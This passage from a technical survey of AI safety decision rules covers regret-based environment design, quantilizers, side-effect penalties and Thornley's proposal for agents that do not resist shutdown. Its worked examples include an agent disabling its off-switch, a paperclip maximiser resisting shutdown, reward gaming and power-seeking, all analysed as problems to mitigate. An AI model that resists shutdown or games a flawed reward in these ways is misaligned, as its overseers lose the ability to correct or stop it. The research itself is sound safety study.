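| Cheese on a dish | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys as well as chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

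In the third environment the reward is for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. When keys are scarce it makes sense to collect them all, but when there are ten keys and only three chests, most of the keys are a waste of time. (These classifications are approximate, since some mazes block the way to the cheese or to the chests.)

They varied α from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0 and 1 as baselines, and compared three training methods. Domain randomisation samples new levels from the training distribution throughout. *Robust prioritized level replay* (PLR⊥) also samples levels at random, but keeps the ones with the highest estimated regret in a buffer of 4,096 and trains only on those. *ACCEL* adds small random edits to the levels in the buffer. In the main experiments, these edits could move walls or the mouse's starting position, for example, but couldn't move the cheese out of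 the corner.

The two regret-based methods used two estimates of regret. The "max-latest" estimate is the highest return so far in any episode on the level minus the agent's current average return. The "oracle-latest" estimate replaces the highest return so far with the true maximum, which a graph algorithm calculates for each maze.

Domain randomisation misgeneralized in the corner and chest environments until about 10 per cent of the training levels were distinguishing. In the dish environment, 1 per cent was enough. The regret-based methods generally needed fewer distinguishing levels. In the corner environment, all of them generalized correctly at 1 per cent, and some did so at lower values. ACCEL with the oracle generalized correctly in all three environments at every positive α, even when only 1 training level in 100,000 was distinguishing. The buffers show that in most cases the adversary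 picked distinguishing levels far more often than they occurred in the training distribution, which explains why the regret-based methods needed fewer of them.

The failures were mostly the kind the theory describes. The agents that did badly in distinguishing levels still did well in ordinary ones and scored highly on the proxy goal, so they had not simply failed to learn. Training with a maximin adversary didn't help, because the resulting agents weren't capable in any of the levels.

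But the regret-based methods fell well short of the result in Theorem 2. PLR⊥ can only replay levels that it has sampled, so it fails when distinguishing levels are too rare to be sampled. With max-latest estimates, it was the least robust of the regret-based methods overall. At α = 0, ACCEL succeeded only in additional experiments where the edits could create distinguishing levels. Even some of the successful corner agents reliably missed the cheese in certain positions.

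In keys and chests, ACCEL with max-latest estimates did worse than domain randomisation. With only three chests in a level, an agent is unlikely to get a high return by chance. If no episode in a level has come close to the best possible return, the benchmark is too low, and an agent that wastes time on keys appears to have little regret. The adversary then tends to choose other levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's greater flexibility made this worse by letting the adversary follow the biased estimates further than PLR⊥ could.

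### When no policy is best everywhere

Suppose that A, B and C in the earlier table are policies and that the two states are levels. If the agent can observe the level, it can choose a different policy for each one. When only A and B are available, it plays A in level 1 and B in level 2, with payoffs of 10 and 5. When C is added, it still plays A in level 1 but plays C in level 2, for a payoff of 12. Its regret is zero in both cases, and adding C changes its behaviour only in the level where it plays C.

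An agent that can't tell the levels apart has to play the same way in both. Minimax regret then switches from A to B when C is added to the set of policies, as it did for the planner.

In training, C has this effect by changing how often the agent sees each level. When only A and B are available, the agent and the adversary reach an equilibrium in which the adversary picks level 1 in 5/11 of the rounds (about 45.5 per cent), and A and B earn the same on average. Adding C to the class lowers that share to 7/16 (43.75 per cent). A then earns about 4.38 on average and B about 4.56, so the agent stops playing A. An engineer who looked only at the training levels would see a small shift towards level 2 and no change in the rewards for A or B on either level.

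A developer can enlarge the policy class by giving the agent a bigger network or more memory. This can remove the problem if it lets the agent work out which level it is in, but it can cause a reversal if it only adds a policy like C.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues cover such agents in a third theorem, which restricts both the agent's choice and the benchmark to a class of policies Φ. The guarantee weakens from ε to ε + g, where g is the lowest maximum regret over all levels that any policy in Φ can achieve, minus the lowest regret that any policy in Φ can achieve in deployment. Suppose deployment consists entirely of level 1 and the agent can't randomise. With only A and B in the class, g is 5, and the agent plays A for the full payoff of 10. Adding C raises g to 7, and the agent switches to B for a payoff of 4, even though C itself would earn −5 in deployment.

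Dennis and colleagues give a guarantee that holds even when no policy is best in every level. Suppose every outcome is either a success or a failure, and payoffs within each group differ by less than the gap between the groups. If some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, minimax regret will pick a policy that does so. In their example, one policy earns 75 in each of five levels, and five others earn 100 in four levels and 0 in the fifth, each failing in a different level. The first policy averages 75 and the others average 80, but minimax regret picks the first because its largest regret is 25, compared with 100 for the others. This guarantee also depends on the class of policies. Adding a policy that succeeds only in a level where all the others fail removes the guarantee, unless some policy can succeed both in that level and wherever success was already possible.

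### Regret that training cannot reduce

When no policy is best everywhere, some regret remains however long the agent trains, and the adversary keeps returning to the levels that cause it. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call the result *regret stagnation*. In one of their examples, the agent reaches a fork and has to turn left or right with no clue to where the goal is. It gets 1 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one, so it can do no better than guess, which leaves a regret of 1. The adversary can also choose ordinary mazes, which the agent could learn to solve, but their regret is never above 0.9. An ideal adversary would therefore keep choosing forks, and the agent would hardly ever practise in the mazes.

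Another of their environments has 64 levers, one of which is correct. When the agent can see which one, the reward is 1 for pulling it and −1 for pulling any other. When the answer is hidden, the rewards are 10 and −10. Guessing then averages about −9.7, while a policy that always pulled the correct lever would get 10, so the regret is about 19.7. When the answer is visible, regret can't exceed 2, even for an agent that always pulls the wrong lever. Minimax regret therefore doesn't distinguish an agent that uses the visible answer from one that ignores it. PLR⊥ trained almost entirely on levels where the answer was hidden, and its agent failed when the answer was visible.

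The large benchmark in the hidden levels comes from 64 policies of the form "always pull lever 17". They belong in the reference set because the agent can carry out any one of them, but it has no information about which to use.

Beukman and colleagues propose a refinement called *Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret*. It first finds a minimax regret policy and fixes the agent's behaviour for every sequence of observations and actions that can occur in the worst levels. It then minimises the largest regret over the remaining levels, changing only behaviour not yet fixed, and repeats this until none are left. Their algorithm, ReMiDi, approximates this by running a few rounds. The agent it trained solved every visible lever level and did as well as PLR⊥ on the hidden ones. With four simulated robots learning to walk, where some levels required a blind guess, ReMiDi scored between 193 and 344,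 and PLR⊥ between −50 and 126.

They designed these environments to contain regret that training can't remove, and acknowledge that it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason they give is that existing estimates of regret are inaccurate, so better estimates could make stagnation more common. The refinement also doesn't prevent the switch from A to B. It only chooses among policies that tie under the original rule, so every policy it returns is still a minimax regret policy for the full set of levels.

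### A benchmark made from what training has found

When the program estimates regret from experience, the reference set grows as training proceeds. Suppose an agent that can't tell the two levels apart has so far learned only A and B. If no episode has earned more than 5 in level 2, the benchmark there is 5, and the estimated regrets favour A. Once an antagonist learns C, or a single lucky episode earns 12 there, the estimates favour B. Two training runs with the same agent, levels and rewards could end with different policies because only one of them came across C.

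PAIRED's guarantees reflect this dependence. Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist's policy is a minimax regret policy if training reaches an equilibrium where the antagonist and the adversary jointly make their best response to it. Without that coordination, they prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every level, which can be a very low standard. Suppose neither agent ever moves and the adversary always builds an impossible maze. Neither agent can gain by moving, and the adversary can't create regret by building a different maze, since both agents would score zero there too. This is an equilibrium without coordination, even though the protagonist has learned nothing.

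Dennis and colleagues also tried replacing the antagonist with a population of agents, estimating regret as the best score in the population minus the average. This enlarges the reference set, but it did worse than a single fixed antagonist in their tests, which they attribute to the adversary no longer having the same partner to coordinate with throughout. In a search over settings, they tried giving the protagonist fewer steps than the antagonist to find the goal. The benchmark can then come from a path the protagonist has no time to complete, so the reference set includes options that are not feasible for it.

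Methods that replay levels usually estimate regret without a second agent. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) describes the two most common estimates. *Maximum Monte Carlo* takes the highest return so far in the level and subtracts the return the agent predicts for itself, averaged over the steps of an episode. This estimate is good only after enough attempts for the highest return so far to approach the true maximum. *Positive value loss* averages the amounts by which results exceed the agent's predictions, counting shortfalls as zero. It does not explicitly compare the agent's policy with another, and Mead and colleagues note that it seems mismatched with regret, although it has worked in practice.

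Both estimates tend to favour levels that the agent already solves often. On a level that is solvable but very hard, the agent rarely gets a higher return than it expected and has no high return on record, so the level gets a low score, much as the distinguishing levels did in keys and chests.

Mead and colleagues propose a third estimate, *maximised negative advantage*. Its reference set consists of policies that copy the first part of the agent's path and then revert to the agent's normal behaviour. Suppose the agent predicts a return of 0.4 at the start of a maze, 0.7 after a few good moves and 0.1 after a wrong turn. Ignoring discounting and rewards along the way, a policy that repeated the good moves and then behaved as usual would earn 0.7 from the start. The best policy must earn at least that much, so the regret is at least 0.3. The estimate is therefore a lower bound on regret if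 the environment is deterministic and the predictions are accurate.

In practice the agent learns its predictions, and if they are too optimistic, an impossible maze can appear to have high regret. Mead and colleagues therefore give a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved. This excludes impossible levels, but it also excludes solvable ones until the agent first solves them. They report that the new estimate outperformed the existing ones, especially in larger environments when combined with a method that builds each level while the agent explores it.

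*TRACED* (2025) corrects the regret estimate differently, by adding a term to positive value loss for errors in predicting how the environment will change. It bounds the error of the original estimate by C₀ + K · E, where E measures the prediction errors and C₀ and K are constants. Adding w · E to the estimate changes the bound to C₀ + |K − w| · E, which falls to its minimum, C₀, when w = K. But a smaller bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error in any particular level.

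Chance can also make the benchmark too high. If a coin toss decides whether a level returns 1 or 0, whatever the agent does, the highest return so far will soon be 1 and the average will stay near 0.5. The difference, about 0.5, is counted as regret, although no policy could do better. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes misestimation as a fundamental challenge for the field and warns that the adversary may overemphasise tasks where the agent does badly because of randomness.

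A developer can avoid the benchmark by choosing levels according to how often the agent succeeds. One such method, Sampling for Learnability, scores a level as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate, so it favours levels that the agent solves about half the time. Other policies don't affect the score, but the objective is no longer to minimise regret, so the guarantees of Theorem 2 don't apply. According to Mead and colleagues, estimating p accurately also takes many more attempts per level than estimating regret in the usual way.

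The most direct remedy is to find the best policy for each level separately. The oracle for keys and chests does this by checking 21,600 orders for collecting keys and opening chests, which is practical only because the maze is small and its rules are known. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses a more general method, FARR, which trains a new policy for every level whose regret it evaluates. On a limited budget, a developer using FARR has to choose between a good benchmark for a few levels and a poor one for many.

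## Quantilizers, satisficing and penalties for side effects

Regret-based training pushes an agent towards the highest possible return, which is risky if the reward leaves out something that matters. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a program that maximises its stock market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash. It introduced a paper by Jessica Taylor, published in 2016, which proposed an agent that picks at random among fairly good actions instead of taking the best one. Other researchers keep the maximising agent but subtract a penalty when it changes its surroundings. These proposals compare actions with a distribution, a threshold or the option of doing nothing, and each comparison can make the agent's choice depend on which other options are available.

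### Sampling from the top fraction

Taylor's agent, the *quantilizer*, uses an estimated utility U, a fraction q between 0 and 1, and a *base distribution* D, which gives the probability of each action under some trusted way of behaving. For example, D might give the probability that a person would take each action. The quantilizer ranks the actions by U and samples one from the top fraction q of D.

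Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, defines the rule exactly, and the following version is equivalent. Number the actions so that U(a₁) ≤ … ≤ U(aₙ). Start from aₙ and work down until the actions covered so far have a total base probability of at least q. If the last action reached is aₖ, the quantilizer takes aᵢ with probability Q(aᵢ), where

- Q(aᵢ) = D(aᵢ)/q if i > k,
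- Q(aₖ) = 1 − Σ_{j>k} D(aⱼ)/q,
- Q(aᵢ) = 0 if i < k.

When q = 1, the quantilizer reproduces D. As q approaches 0, it ends up taking only the best action with positive probability under D.

The quantilizer takes any action at most 1/q times as often as D does. Every action except aₖ has a probability of either D(aᵢ)/q or zero, so it meets this bound. The actions from aₖ upwards have a total probability of at least q under D, so D(aₖ) + Σ_{j>k} D(aⱼ) ≥ q. Dividing by q and rearranging gives D(aₖ)/q ≥ 1 − Σ_{j>k} D(aⱼ)/q, where the right-hand side is Q(aₖ).

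A bound on harm follows. Let h(a) ≥ 0 be the harm from action a that U leaves out. Then

Σₐ Q(a) · h(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σₐ D(a) · h(a).

With q = 0.1, the expected harm is at most ten times what it would be under D, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. The quantilizer also has the highest expected U of any rule that gives each action at most 1/q times its base probability.

The proof requires that h(a) is never negative. Suppose nine-tenths of the base actions have a hidden benefit of 1 and the other tenth have a hidden harm of 9. The average hidden harm under D is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.1 might select only from the harmful tenth and lose 9 every time. Carey's version of the bound allows for this by subtracting a further (1 − q)/q times the largest possible hidden benefit. Carey also shows that if hidden harms and benefits are both unlimited, only exact imitation of D has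 any guarantee.

### Padding the menu

Suppose an agent has ten actions with estimated utilities from 1 to 10, and number each action by its utility. All ten are equally likely under D. With q = 0.2, the agent takes action 9 or action 10, each with probability 1/2.

If we add ten poor actions with a utility of 0 and keep D uniform over the longer menu, each action has a base probability of 1/20, so the top fifth covers four actions. The agent now takes actions 7, 8, 9 and 10 with probability 1/4 each. It never takes the poor actions, but adding them raises the combined probability of actions 7 and 8 from 0 to 1/2. If we count every action with a positive probability as chosen, the rule violates contraction consistency, because the agent chooses action 8 from the menu of twenty but not from the menu of ten. The rule also violates Luce's version of IIA, because the odds of action 10 against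 action 8 change.

If even one poor action is added to the original ten, the agent takes actions 9 and 10 with probability 5/11 each and action 8 with probability 1/11. If forty are added, the top fifth of the menu is exactly the original ten, so the agent picks among them with equal probability and its expected utility falls from 9.5 to 5.5.

The bound on harm still holds, but it is relative to the base distribution D, which changes with the menu. Suppose action 8 causes a hidden harm of 100 and the other actions cause none. On the short menu, the expected harm under D is 10, so the bound is 50, and the agent's expected harm is 0. Adding the ten poor actions lowers the expected harm under D to 5 and the bound to 25, but raises the agent's expected harm to 25. If action 10 were the harmful one, adding the same ten actions would reduce the agent's expected harm from 50 to 25.

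Removing poor actions has the opposite effect, and an engineer might easily cause it by accident when filtering out bad candidates before ranking the rest. Discarding the worst half of D doubles the probability of each remaining action. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 then behaves like one with q = 0.1 on the full menu, so it can take an action ten times as often as the original D does, rather than five times.

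Duplicates also change the probabilities. If action 10 appears twice on the menu, its probability rises from 1/2 to 10/11, and action 9 gets the remaining 1/11. Listing the same plan in two wordings, or with start times a minute apart, would have the same effect. Savage's convention of counting duplicates as one act would prevent this, but a program would have to recognise the duplicates.

A uniform base distribution is a natural default, and the thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses it in one of its results on quantilizers. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives an argument that similarly depends on counting outcomes. In its simplified Pac-Man game, the player either dies to a ghost or survives to eat a cherry or an apple. An agent that picks uniformly at random among these three outcomes survives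 two times in three. A maximiser also survives under most assignments of utilities, because for every assignment that makes death best, swapping utilities gives two others that make a fruit best. The paper extends this argument to a wide range of decision procedures. However, the count depends on how the outcomes are described, and if the list distinguished two ways to die, the argument would no longer favour survival.

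### Fixing the base distribution

A designer can prevent most of these effects by fixing D before anyone lists the options. If D describes what people do, then adding an action that no person would take changes nothing, however high its estimated utility. Splitting an action into equivalent versions doesn't change its total chance of being chosen either, as long as the versions' base probabilities add up to the original one.

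The guarantee requires excluding actions with zero base probability. Carey shows that if a rule ever takes such an action, its expected harm has no upper limit, because the harm from that action doesn't enter the average under D. The exclusion also means the agent can never use a good plan that nobody would have tried.

Even with D fixed, the program needs a rule for when actions become unavailable. Suppose D is uniform over all twenty actions, and the ten poor ones become unavailable. If the program rescales D to cover the rest, the agent goes back to taking only actions 9 and 10. The program could instead keep the original cut-off, so that actions 7 to 10 still qualify. But if action 10 then becomes unavailable and the other three share its probability, each has probability 1/3, above the limit of D(a)/q = 1/4. The program could stay within the limit by doing nothing a quarter of the time,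 but this is safe only if doing nothing is harmless.

### Where a trusted distribution could come from

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) state the guarantee in terms of errors in the estimated utility. If the average error under a trusted distribution is at most c, then a quantilizer that samples from the top fraction f overestimates its results by at most c/f on average. They ask where trusted distributions come from and how to estimate c. They also caution that reducing f may seem to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly without warning.

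Human behaviour is the usual proposal for the base distribution, but a designer must model it from a sample. If the model overestimates how often people take an action, the bound on how often the quantilizer takes it rises by the same factor. For example, if people take a harmful action once in 100,000 decisions and the model estimates once in 1,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can take the action up to 1,000 times as often as people do, instead of ten times.

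The designer also has to decide what counts as one action. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. With q = 0.1 at each of three steps, a sequence of actions can be up to 10³ = 1,000 times as likely as under D, even though each step stays within the limit of 1/q = 10. Carey avoids this by treating whole policies as the actions, which limits the factor to 1/q but requires a trusted distribution over policies.

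A language model trained on human writing could also supply D. Best-of-n sampling, which draws several answers from the model and keeps the best, is a related method. But the model's probabilities depend on the prompt, so if the prompt lists the options, adding one can change the probabilities D assigns to the others before any ranking.

### Thresholds and weights

MIRI describes quantilization as a way to formalise *satisficing*, which means accepting any action that reaches some minimum level of expected utility. We can compare the quantilizer with three simpler rules on the same ten actions:

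- Fixed threshold: pick evenly among actions with a utility of at least 9.
- Relative threshold: pick evenly among actions that are at least four-fifths of the way from the worst utility on the menu to the best.
- Exponential weights: take each action with probability proportional to D(a) · exp(U(a)), where D is uniform.

| Rule | Ten actions | Ten poor actions added | Action 10 listed twice |
|---|---|---|---|
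| Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | 9 and 10: 50% each | 7 to 10: 25% each | 10: 91%, 9: 9% |
| Fixed threshold | 9 and 10: 50% each | No change | 10: 67%, 9: 33% |
| Relative threshold | 9 and 10: 50% each | 8 to 10: 33% each | 10: 67%, 9: 33% |
| Exponential weights | 10: 63%, 9: 23%, others: 14% | Almost no change | 10: 77%, 9: 14%, others: 8% |

With a fixed threshold, adding an action that falls short has no effect, and adding one that meets it lowers the probability of every other acceptable action by the same amount. But the designer has to know in advance what level is achievable. If no action on the menu reaches 9, the rule selects nothing, and if every action does, their ranking has no effect on the choice. The rule also doesn't limit how often the agent takes an unusual action. If the only acceptable action is one that people take once in a million decisions, the agent takes it every time.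 MIRI mentions the objection that a satisficer might build a maximiser, since that would be an effective way to reach the threshold. A quantilizer would probably not do so if D gives that action a very low probability.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gives a guarantee for an agent that it calls quantilising, although the agent uses a fixed threshold. The agent in effect samples evenly from the situations with an observed reward of at least δ. If the observed reward is wrong, or corrupt, in m of these N situations, the average true reward is at least δ(1 − m/N). With δ = 0.9 and 10 of 100 situations corrupt, the average is at least 0.81. Adding situations below the threshold doesn't affect the guarantee, but adding corrupt ones above it weakens the guarantee.

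A relative threshold adapts to the available actions, but it also makes the rule option-set dependent. Under the rule in the table, the threshold depends on how bad the worst action is, not on how many poor actions there are. Adding a single action with a utility of −10 lowers the threshold to 6, so the agent picks with equal probability among actions 6 to 10.

Exponential weighting is the softmax rule with a base distribution, so it satisfies Luce's condition as long as the ratios of the base probabilities stay the same. Here action 10 is always e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as action 9. But the rule has no fixed limit, like the quantilizer's 1/q, on how much it can multiply an action's base probability. Suppose the ten actions share a total base probability of 0.999, and an eleventh has a base probability of 0.001 and an estimated utility of 20. The agent takes the eleventh action about 99.3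 per cent of the time, nearly 1,000 times its base probability. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 takes it at most 0.5 per cent of the time, so it is much safer if the utility of 20 is an error.

A rule can have both fixed odds and a limit if its weights stay within a fixed range. For example, a rule could multiply the base probability by 5 for actions with a utility of at least 9 and by 1 for the rest, then rescale. No action is more than five times as likely as under D, and the odds between two actions never depend on a third. But on the ten-action menu, the agent chooses action 9 or 10 only 56 per cent of the time, and its expected utility is 7.3, compared with 9.5 for the quantilizer with the same limit.

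### Penalties measured against doing nothing

A designer can also leave the maximising agent in place and subtract a penalty for side effects from its reward. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, base the penalty on how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies a list of auxiliary reward functions R₁, …, Rₙ, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total discounted reward the agent could get under Rᵢ if it took action a in situation s and then did whatever was best for Rᵢ. Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent's modified reward is

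R(s, a) − λ · [ Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ] / [ Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅) ],

where R is the reward for the task and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

For example, a robot has to cross a room, and the short route breaks a vase. One auxiliary function rewards displaying the vase and the other rewards painting a wall. With λ = 1:

| Action | Task reward | Attainable for vase | Attainable for wall | Penalty | Total |
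|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Short route | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10/20 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Long route | 0.8 | 10 | 9 | 1/20 = 0.05 | 0.75 |

The robot takes the long route. Adding a third route doesn't change these totals, as long as it doesn't affect what the robot can do later. In this respect the rule is like minimax regret with a fixed reference set, except that the only reference is doing nothing.

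However, adding a later option that the robot never uses can change its choice between the two original routes. Suppose someone leaves a repair kit in the room, so that after breaking the vase the robot could still attain 9 for displaying it. The penalty for the short route falls to 0.05 and its total rises to 0.95, so the robot now takes that route and breaks the vase. It has no reason to use the kit, because the task doesn't reward repairs.

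The choice of auxiliary functions also affects what the robot does. If the designer lists the wall function three times, the totals without the kit become 0.75 for the short route and 0.725 for the long one, so the robot breaks the vase.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use a related measure that counts situations the agent can no longer reach. Let ρ(x; y) be how easily the agent can reach situation y from situation x, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1. If the agent is in x and the reference situation is x′, the penalty is the average of max(ρ(x′; y) − ρ(x; y), 0) over all situations y. Suppose there are four situations, and the agent could reach all of them if it did nothing. Pushing a box to one side leaves three reachable, and pushing it into a corner leaves one. If we ignore how long it takes to reach them, the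 penalties are 0.25 and 0.75. A simpler penalty based only on whether the agent can return to the reference situation would be the same for both pushes if neither is reversible.

Relative reachability penalises only losses, while Turner and colleagues also penalise gains. They argue that an agent facing shutdown could increase its ability to pursue almost any goal by avoiding shutdown, and that a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

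### What doing nothing means

Since every action's penalty depends on the reference, changing the reference can reorder all the options. Krakovna and colleagues compare three choices:

- The *starting state* is the situation when the agent began. In their sushi example, a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi makes the starting situation unreachable, so the agent has an incentive to take the dish off the belt.
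- *Inaction* is the situation that would have resulted if the agent had never acted. In another example, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so after collecting the reward the agent puts it back on the belt to reduce the penalty.
- *Stepwise inaction* is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. This gives no incentive to put the vase back, because the agent pays for saving it only once.

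Even stepwise inaction is a poor baseline where doing nothing is dangerous. A fast-moving car that does nothing may drift off the road, so steering safely would count as a large change in what the car can attain.

Delayed effects are another difficulty that depends on later options. Turner and colleagues consider an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. The only auxiliary function gives 1 for every step the agent stays on, with a discount factor γ. Disabling the switch at the first step has a value of 1/(1 − γ). Doing nothing has a value of γ/(1 − γ), because the agent could still disable the switch at the second step. The penalty before scaling is the difference between these values, which is only 1. With γ = 0.996, comparing disabling the switch with being shut down would give a penalty of 250. The remedy is to compare the results of each action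 when the agent does nothing for several steps afterward, which requires a model of the environment.

### Tests from 2018 to 2026

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of references and measures in small grid worlds. The stepwise reference avoided the bad incentives when they combined it with relative reachability or attainable utility. The simpler reachability penalty failed in the box environment with every reference. They describe the environments as simplistic and the results as a proof of concept.

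In 2019, Turner and colleagues tested their penalty in five grid worlds with random auxiliary functions. As few as five were enough to prevent side effects, which supports their claim that the ability to pursue one goal tends to correlate with the ability to pursue others. The version that learned without a model of the environment still disabled its off-switch, for the reason given above. With λ above 1, agents never finished a task by reaching the goal, because ending the episode removed everything they could attain. Every agent had the same five actions, so the tests don't show how changing the available actions affects the penalty.

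*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applied the method to SafeLife, a more complicated environment. According to *Be Considerate* (2021), a single auxiliary function, computed with a neural network that compresses observations, worked well there. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists three remaining limitations of the original method: it must compute the best achievable value for every auxiliary function, it has no principled way to set λ, and it doesn't formally guarantee how often the agent will violate a safety requirement. The choice of λ can change what the agent does. In the vase example without the repair kit, the robot takes the long route only if λ is above 4/9.

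Carey's 2019 experiments tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with a flawed reward. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, although the real aim was to move forward without falling. The quantilizers ranked recorded human attempts by the flawed reward and learned to imitate the top fraction, q. In all three tasks, they outperformed agents that maximised the flawed reward. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better in the hopping task than an agent that imitated all the attempts, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than that agent in the other two tasks, a car on a hill and a pinball game. The theoretical guarantee applied only to the pinball game.

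The recordings in these experiments are in effect the menu. The hopping task had 3,835 of them, so q = 0.01 selects about 38. Adding 3,835 clumsy attempts would have expanded the top 1 per cent to about 77 recordings, half of them previously excluded. So whoever collects the demonstrations influences how selective the quantilizer is, even if q stays the same.

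## Agents that do not rank every pair of options

A quantilizer ranks all its actions, then chooses at random from the top fraction. Other researchers have proposed agents whose preferences leave some pairs of options unranked. One proposal uses these unranked pairs to keep an agent from resisting shutdown.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, illustrates the idea with ice cream. A person may have no preference between mint and pistachio, and still have none when the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though he prefers mint with chips to plain mint. No utility function can represent these preferences, because pistachio would need the same utility as both kinds of mint, while mint with chips would need more than plain mint.

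If an agent were indifferent between options A and B, it would prefer any improved version of A to B. A *preferential gap* is a lack of preference that persists despite some improvement or worsening of one option. Preferences with at least one such gap are *incomplete*.

### Maximality and E-admissibility

*Maximality* permits an option if the agent prefers nothing else on the menu to it. It permits both A and B when they are the only options. If A+ is added, it permits only A+ and B, because the agent prefers A+ to A.

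This rule satisfies contraction consistency, because if the agent prefers nothing on a menu to x, removing other options doesn't change that. It also satisfies gamma, because if the agent prefers nothing on either of two menus to x, it prefers nothing on the combined menu to x. But it violates beta, which requires that if A and B can both be chosen from a menu, then after options are added, either both can still be chosen or neither can. The rule violates this because adding A+ rules out A but not B.

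The violation is milder than the one in minimax regret, because A+ is an option that the agent might take. If preferences are transitive and the menu is finite, adding an option that maximality doesn't permit doesn't change which other options are permitted. Suppose the agent prefers the new option z to x, but prefers something else to z. Then it prefers some permitted option y to z, and therefore to x. Since y was already on the menu, x was already ruled out before z was added.

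Incomplete preferences can also come from uncertainty about probabilities. Suppose an agent has a set of distributions and prefers one option to another only if its expected payoff is higher under all of them. *E-admissibility* is a stricter rule for such agents, which permits an option only if it is best on the menu under at least one distribution in the set. The two rules disagree in this example, where the set contains every distribution over the two states:

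| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| f | 10 | 0 |
| g | 0 | 10 |
| h | 4 | 4 |

If f is the only alternative, h is best when the probability of state 1 is below 0.4. If g is the only alternative, h is best when that probability is above 0.6. When all three options are available, h is never best, because either f or g always has an expected payoff of at least 5. E-admissibility therefore permits h from each pair but not from the full menu, which violates gamma. Maximality permits h from the full menu because neither f nor g beats it under every distribution. If the agent can toss a fair coin to choose between f and g, maximality also rejects h, because the coin toss has an expected payoff of 5 in both states.

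Under E-admissibility, as under maximality, adding a decoy that the rule doesn't permit doesn't change which other options it permits. Such a decoy is not best under any distribution in the set, so the best option under each distribution stays the same.

### Thornley's proposal

Thornley wants an agent that has no preference about when its operators shut it down. A *trajectory* is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. If an agent with complete preferences is indifferent between a short trajectory and a long one, any improvement to either one makes the agent prefer that one. The agent may then resist shutdown if it prefers the long trajectory, or seek shutdown if it prefers the short one.

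Thornley proposes training agents to have *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories* (POST). These agents have preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. He defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X when offered only those two, and lacks a preference between them if it would choose at random.

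*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) lists menu independence among the assumptions of Thornley's earlier theorem on why shutdown is a problem. The new proposal keeps pairwise preferences fixed across menus but drops completeness.

An agent that chose at random between resisting and allowing shutdown would not be safe. Thornley's answer is that a competent agent is never certain how long it will run, so it chooses between lotteries over trajectories. His argument has four steps:

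1. With three further conditions, POST extends to lotteries. The agent then has preferences only between lotteries that give positive probability to exactly the same lengths.
2. An agent with no preference between several outcomes won't pay to make one of them more likely. A customer with no preference between the flavours on a prize wheel, for example, won't bribe the shopkeeper to bias the spin.
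3. The agent therefore satisfies *Neutrality*. Suppose two lotteries give positive probability to the same lengths. If X is at least as good as Y given each length, and better given some length, the agent always chooses X over Y.
4. Resisting shutdown almost always uses resources that the agent could have spent on its goals. Some way of allowing shutdown is then better in the sense of step 3, and maximality excludes resistance.

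Thornley tests this on an agent that cares only about making paperclips:

| | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Probability of late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists. A neutral agent allows shutdown, because this gives one more paperclip at either length.

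Under contraction consistency, an agent that rejects resistance when the only alternative is to allow shutdown must also reject it from any larger menu containing both options. Adding options therefore can't lead the agent to resist. Removing the better way of allowing shutdown can, so the guarantee doesn't hold if the planner never lists that option.

Thornley also discusses a case where Neutrality doesn't settle the choice. Suppose the agent would treat its survival after resisting as evidence of its own power, and so expect to make 10 paperclips by late shutdown. Resisting now gives 0 paperclips with early shutdown or 10 with late shutdown, and allowing shutdown still gives 1 or 3, so neither option is better in both cases. Adding a form of resistance that uses fewer resources, and gives 0 or 11, eliminates the original form but not the option of allowing shutdown. This has the same structure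 as A+, A and B. Thornley finds this somewhat reassuring, because the added form of resistance raises the probability of late shutdown only from 0.1 to 0.1001.

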